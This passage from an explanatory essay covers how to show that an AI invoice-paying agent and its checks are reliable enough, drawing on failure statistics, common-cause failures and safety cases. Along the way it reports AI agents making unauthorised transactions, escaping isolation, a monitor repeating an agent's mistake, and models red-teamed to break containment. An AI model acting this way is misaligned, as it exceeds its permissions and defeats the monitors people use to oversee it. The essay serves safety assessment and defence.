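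Testing directly for a shared weakness again requires many tasks, because the agent rarely fails. To show that the check misses at most 1 in 100 of the agent's own failures, the company needs about 300 of them, and an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks takes 300,000 tasks to produce them. Planting failures avoids the wait, but they are useful evidence only if they resemble the real ones. Hard test cases produce failures faster. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of OpenAI's simulated office tasks, and at that rate 300 failures would take about 7,000 tasks. The company would then have to argue that failures on hard cases get past the check as often as failures on ordinary invoices do.

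McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe two ways that safety engineers expect separate parts to fail together. In a common mode failure, the parts fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they run the same software. In a common cause failure, one event such as a flood disables several parts almost at once. McDermid and colleagues ask whether analysis of these failures could help assess the safeguards around AI models.

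An invoice agent and an AI checker could have both problems. They may be versions of one model or have learned from much the same text, and they may read the same forged letter. Using another developer's model for the checker might reduce the first problem, but both systems would still read the forged letter. A checker that reads the agent's explanation can also repeat the agent's mistake, as happened when Anthropic's monitor read Mythos 5's reasoning.

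Experience with conventional software suggests that checks have some value even when they aren't fully independent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, described earlier, separately written programs failed together. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that all the programmers worked from the same specification, so writing separate versions could not have protected against a mistake in it. It also reports Hatton's reanalysis of the experiment, in which three versions voting together were still five to nine times as reliable on average as a single version. If a checker reduced the invoice agent's failures by that factor, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would fall to between 11 and 20 in 100,000. This would be useful, but far short of the hundredfold improvement calculated by multiplying the failure rates.

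Regulators differ on how much to rely on such diversity. The same paper reports that the European aviation regulator will not accept careful development and quality assurance as the only protection against a shared error that disables all flight controls. The American regulator disagrees, and in 2022 the two were trying to reach a common position.

The invoice company would do better with a check that uses different information. A clerk could phone the supplier on a number the company already had, or ordinary code could compare the account holder's name with the bank's record. A clerk who reads only the agent's summary before approving is a much weaker check because, although a person and a model differ in most other ways, the clerk is relying on the agent's information.

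AI developers also combine safeguards, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection that reduce dependence on any one of them. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain capable models and now monitors them in most settings. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of isolation or contact agents they should be isolated from. These exercises can find a weakness that several layers share, but they don't measure how often the layers would fail together, so they can't justify multiplying the layers' failure rates.

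### Evidence from the design and the model

Safety engineers have long disagreed about whether to count failures or look for faults. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, call the two extremes the statistical and perfectionist positions. On the statistical view, a reliability claim needs support from realistic testing or operation, while on the perfectionist view it needs convincing signs, such as reviews, systematic tests and formal proofs, that the software has no relevant defects.

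The two kinds of claim are compatible. If P is the probability that a program is free of relevant faults, and θ is its failure rate if it isn't, then the chance of getting through T uses without a failure is

P + (1 − P) × (1 − θ)ᵀ

Bertolino and Strigini apply this to software on a type of airliner that makes 3.6 million flights over 30 years. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10 million per flight, which is far too low to demonstrate by testing, leaves a 30% chance of at least one failure. If we are 90% sure that the software has no dangerous fault, that chance is at most 10%, however many flights there are.

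They consider such confidence plausible only in special cases, such as when the program is very simple (it might just compare a sensor reading with a threshold) or when somebody has proved that it can't fail in one particular way. Even then, estimating P requires records of how often similar programs turned out to be free of faults, and companies rarely collect them. A proof also covers only the requirements written in the specification.

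Perfectionists can point to faults that testing is bad at finding. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a program that counts its own runs and produces a wrong result when the counter overflows. It works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fails on 29 February 2020. In both cases a long record without failures would be misleading, but someone reading the code might notice the fault quickly.

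Supporters of testing can point to faults that careful development missed. Bertolino and Strigini mention the first Space Shuttle software, which had more than a 1 in 100 chance of a synchronisation error at start-up. They also mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a fault that was certain to cause the loss of the mission. One realistic test would have exposed that fault. Even if a company is 99% sure its software is perfect, it doesn't know how bad any faults would be until it runs the software.

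Each approach suits a different part of the invoice agent. After reviewing the code that blocks payments to unlisted accounts, engineers might be 95% confident that it has no fault. The chance that the code ever lets such a payment through would then be at most 5%, though it would still allow payments to a fraudster's account that somebody had put on the list. Nobody can review a large model this way, so the company can't claim perfection for the agent itself.

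Examining a model's internal activity could still add to the company's prior belief. Suppose 95% of good agents and 30% of bad ones pass a test of this activity. A pass multiplies the odds that the agent is good by 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2, and raises a starting confidence of 50% to 76%. In the least favourable case calculated earlier, 120,000 clean tasks multiplied the odds by about the same amount. Together, the two results would raise the company's confidence from 50% to about 90%, provided that the two methods don't share a weakness.

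The 95% and the 30% are hard to measure. Researchers would have to try the internal test on agents whose failure rates they already knew, and hardly anybody knows of an agent that fails at most once in a million tasks. For now, such tests are probably more useful for narrower questions, such as whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. Evidence that it doesn't would make one of the assumptions behind the upper bound on the failure rate more credible, though it wouldn't lower the bound.

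### Doubt about the assumptions

All these calculations rest on assumptions that could be false. In 2015, on a mailing list for safety engineers, Drew Rae argued that statistical reliability models can't validate their own predictions, because they depend on assumptions that nobody can test. Peter Ladkin replied that every method has this problem. Someone who offers a proof still has to trust the proof checker and the list of things to prove.

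Peter Bishop, one of the researchers who introduced conservative Bayesian inference, agreed with Rae that this was the key problem. Bishop (2015), in *Statistical Assessment of SW*, gave a formula for the worst case:

expected failure rate = P(assumptions wrong) × 1 + P(assumptions right) × upper bound

The 1 stands for a system that always fails, since if the assumptions are wrong, the tests don't rule that out. With a 1% chance of wrong assumptions and an upper bound of 1 in 100,000, the result is

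0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 1.001%

This is 1,000 times the invoice company's limit, and further testing would barely lower it. If testing lowered the upper bound to one in a billion, the result would still be 1%. To get below 1 in 100,000, the company would have to be more than 99.999% sure of its assumptions. The formula also slightly understates the risk, because it treats a 95% bound as certain.

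The doubt matters much less if the company only asks how confident it can be that the failure rate is below the limit, because a 1% chance that its assumptions are wrong lowers that confidence from 95% to about 94%. The floor applies to the probability that the next task ends in failure, since that probability includes the cases in which the company is badly mistaken.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the same argument about global catastrophes. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, that figure applies only if the report's argument is sound. They suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The overall probability is then just over 1 in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure.

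Their test case was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in reaching such a number is far greater than the number itself.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For the invoice agent, the theory might be that failures occur independently at a constant rate, and the model might be the simulated bank and the replayed mail. If the company is 99% sure of each of the three parts, it is about 97% sure of the whole. The calculations can also be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a study that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, and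 audits that found errors in most of the spreadsheets examined.

The obvious reply to Bishop's formula is that the worst case is rarely that bad. An agent whose test mail was too tidy might fail once in 1,000 tasks on real mail, but it would hardly fail every time. Ord and colleagues' own example assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, not certainty. With that figure, the invoice agent's expected failure rate is

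0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 2 in 100,000

That is twice the limit instead of 1,000 times. The reply is fair, but the company also needs evidence for the 1 in 1,000 figure. It could get this by reading 3,000 randomly chosen records of live work and finding no failures. Such a spot check can do little to show a rate of 1 in 100,000, but it can put an upper bound on the failure rate if the main test was misleading.

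Suppose the spot check also has a 1% chance of resting on wrong assumptions, independently of the main test. Then there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are wrong, and even if the agent always fails in that case, the expected failure rate is about 12 in 100,000. A second argument with different assumptions therefore lowers the floor by a factor of more than 80. The improvement is smaller if the same reviewers judged both sets of records and can't recognise a leaked price list, because the two arguments then share a flaw.

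Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that the true probability could as easily be lower than the estimate as higher. They answer that when an estimate is already extremely low, almost any other value is higher. They limit their concern to very high stakes, such as an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths, and don't think the same extra chance of a house fire deserves attention. This gives the invoice company another reason to cap payments in ordinary software, since the cap limits the loss even if the assumptions about the agent are wrong.

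### Joining the parts in a safety case

In a safety case, a company sets out step by step why its system is safe enough for one stated use in one stated setting, and gives the evidence for each step. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire. Other British industries followed after accidents of their own, most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The regulator sets the goal, and the company has to argue that it has met that goal.

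A short safety case for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No supplier can receive more than $2,000 a day without a clerk's approval | Review and tests of the payment software | The agent may have another way to pay |
| The agent attempts a harmful action in at most 1 task in 1,000 | 3,700 replayed tasks, all read by reviewers, with no failures | Live mail may be harder |
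| The check misses at most 1 in 100 of these attempts | 370 planted failures, all caught | Real failures may look different |
| The agent and the check rarely fail for the same reason | The check uses the bank's records and never sees the agent's explanation | A fraudster may have altered the records |

This layout lets a reader see that the 1 in 100,000 figure depends on the claim in the last row. If that claim is false, the conclusion can be false even when the two test results above it are correct. The case would also have to state which changes to the model or the work would make the evidence out of date.

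Habli and colleagues want such arguments to cover more than the model. Their BIG argument is balanced (it weighs safety against other values such as privacy and fairness), integrated (it connects the technical and social sides) and grounded (it builds on established safety engineering). It includes separate arguments about ethics, the whole system, models trained for one purpose and general-purpose models. The invoice company could take the argument about the general-purpose model from the developer, but it would have to write the argument about its own system. It might also have to explain why its checks delay new suppliers more than old ones.

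McDermid and colleagues argue for starting from the setting because the safety measures a system needs depend on where it is used. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it uses near frail people, while the same robot in a factory may mainly need a reliable way for maintenance staff to switch it off. The researchers also found it hard to analyse an electric motor for cars without knowing whether it would drive one wheel or a whole axle. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, so it is probably even harder to analyse without a specific setting.

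Most early work on safety cases for the most capable AI models focused on whether the model itself could do catastrophic harm, for example by helping somebody make a biological weapon. Buhl and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call this literature "alignment safety cases" and criticise it for concentrating on the moment of deployment. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. In their view, many alignment safety cases amount to saying that the developer looked for problems and found none.

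They acknowledge that the testing is rigorous and that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the rest of a system's life. Habli also helped write the BIG argument and the paper with McDermid, so these three works represent one school of thought and are not independent. Still, their criticism applies directly to statistical evidence, because a safety case should also explain why failures ought to be rare, and a test run without failures shows only that none turned up.

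Others doubt the value of safety cases themselves. Feakins and colleagues report Ryan Greenblatt's view that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Habli and colleagues concede that there is little firm evidence that safety cases make systems safer. They also recall that the review into the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 showed how a safety case can become mere paperwork.

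Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks much of the current discussion turns to verification too early. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anybody to confirm or refute. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence and publish it, so that other scientists can judge it for themselves. Her argument is about catastrophic risk, which there is no settled way to measure. The invoice company's claim is precise enough to check, but a buyer who sees only the vendor's conclusion is in much the same position as the scientists she describes.

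OpenAI moved towards safety cases in September 2026, after its agents had escaped their restrictions several times. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (training in which the model learns from rewards). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that new abilities make them hard to build as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

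*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese news report on the proposal, describes the review process. A colleague who didn't write the safety case writes a dissent that looks for gaps and separately estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior reviewers then examine the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

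This meets part of Feakins and colleagues' criticism because it requires an argument during training, not just before release. But as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of finished models. In November, OpenAI listed safety cases among its new processes and said that a model must pass a safety review before each stage, from research to public release.

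The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines as far better than current practice, but in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* he doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants developers to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. The invoice company would need such a count anyway, because a record of only the payments that got through can't show how much its safety depends on the check.

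The dissent is the easiest part for a small company to copy. Before the invoice agent goes live, someone who wasn't involved in the tests could spend a week trying to get one forged letter past both the agent and the check.
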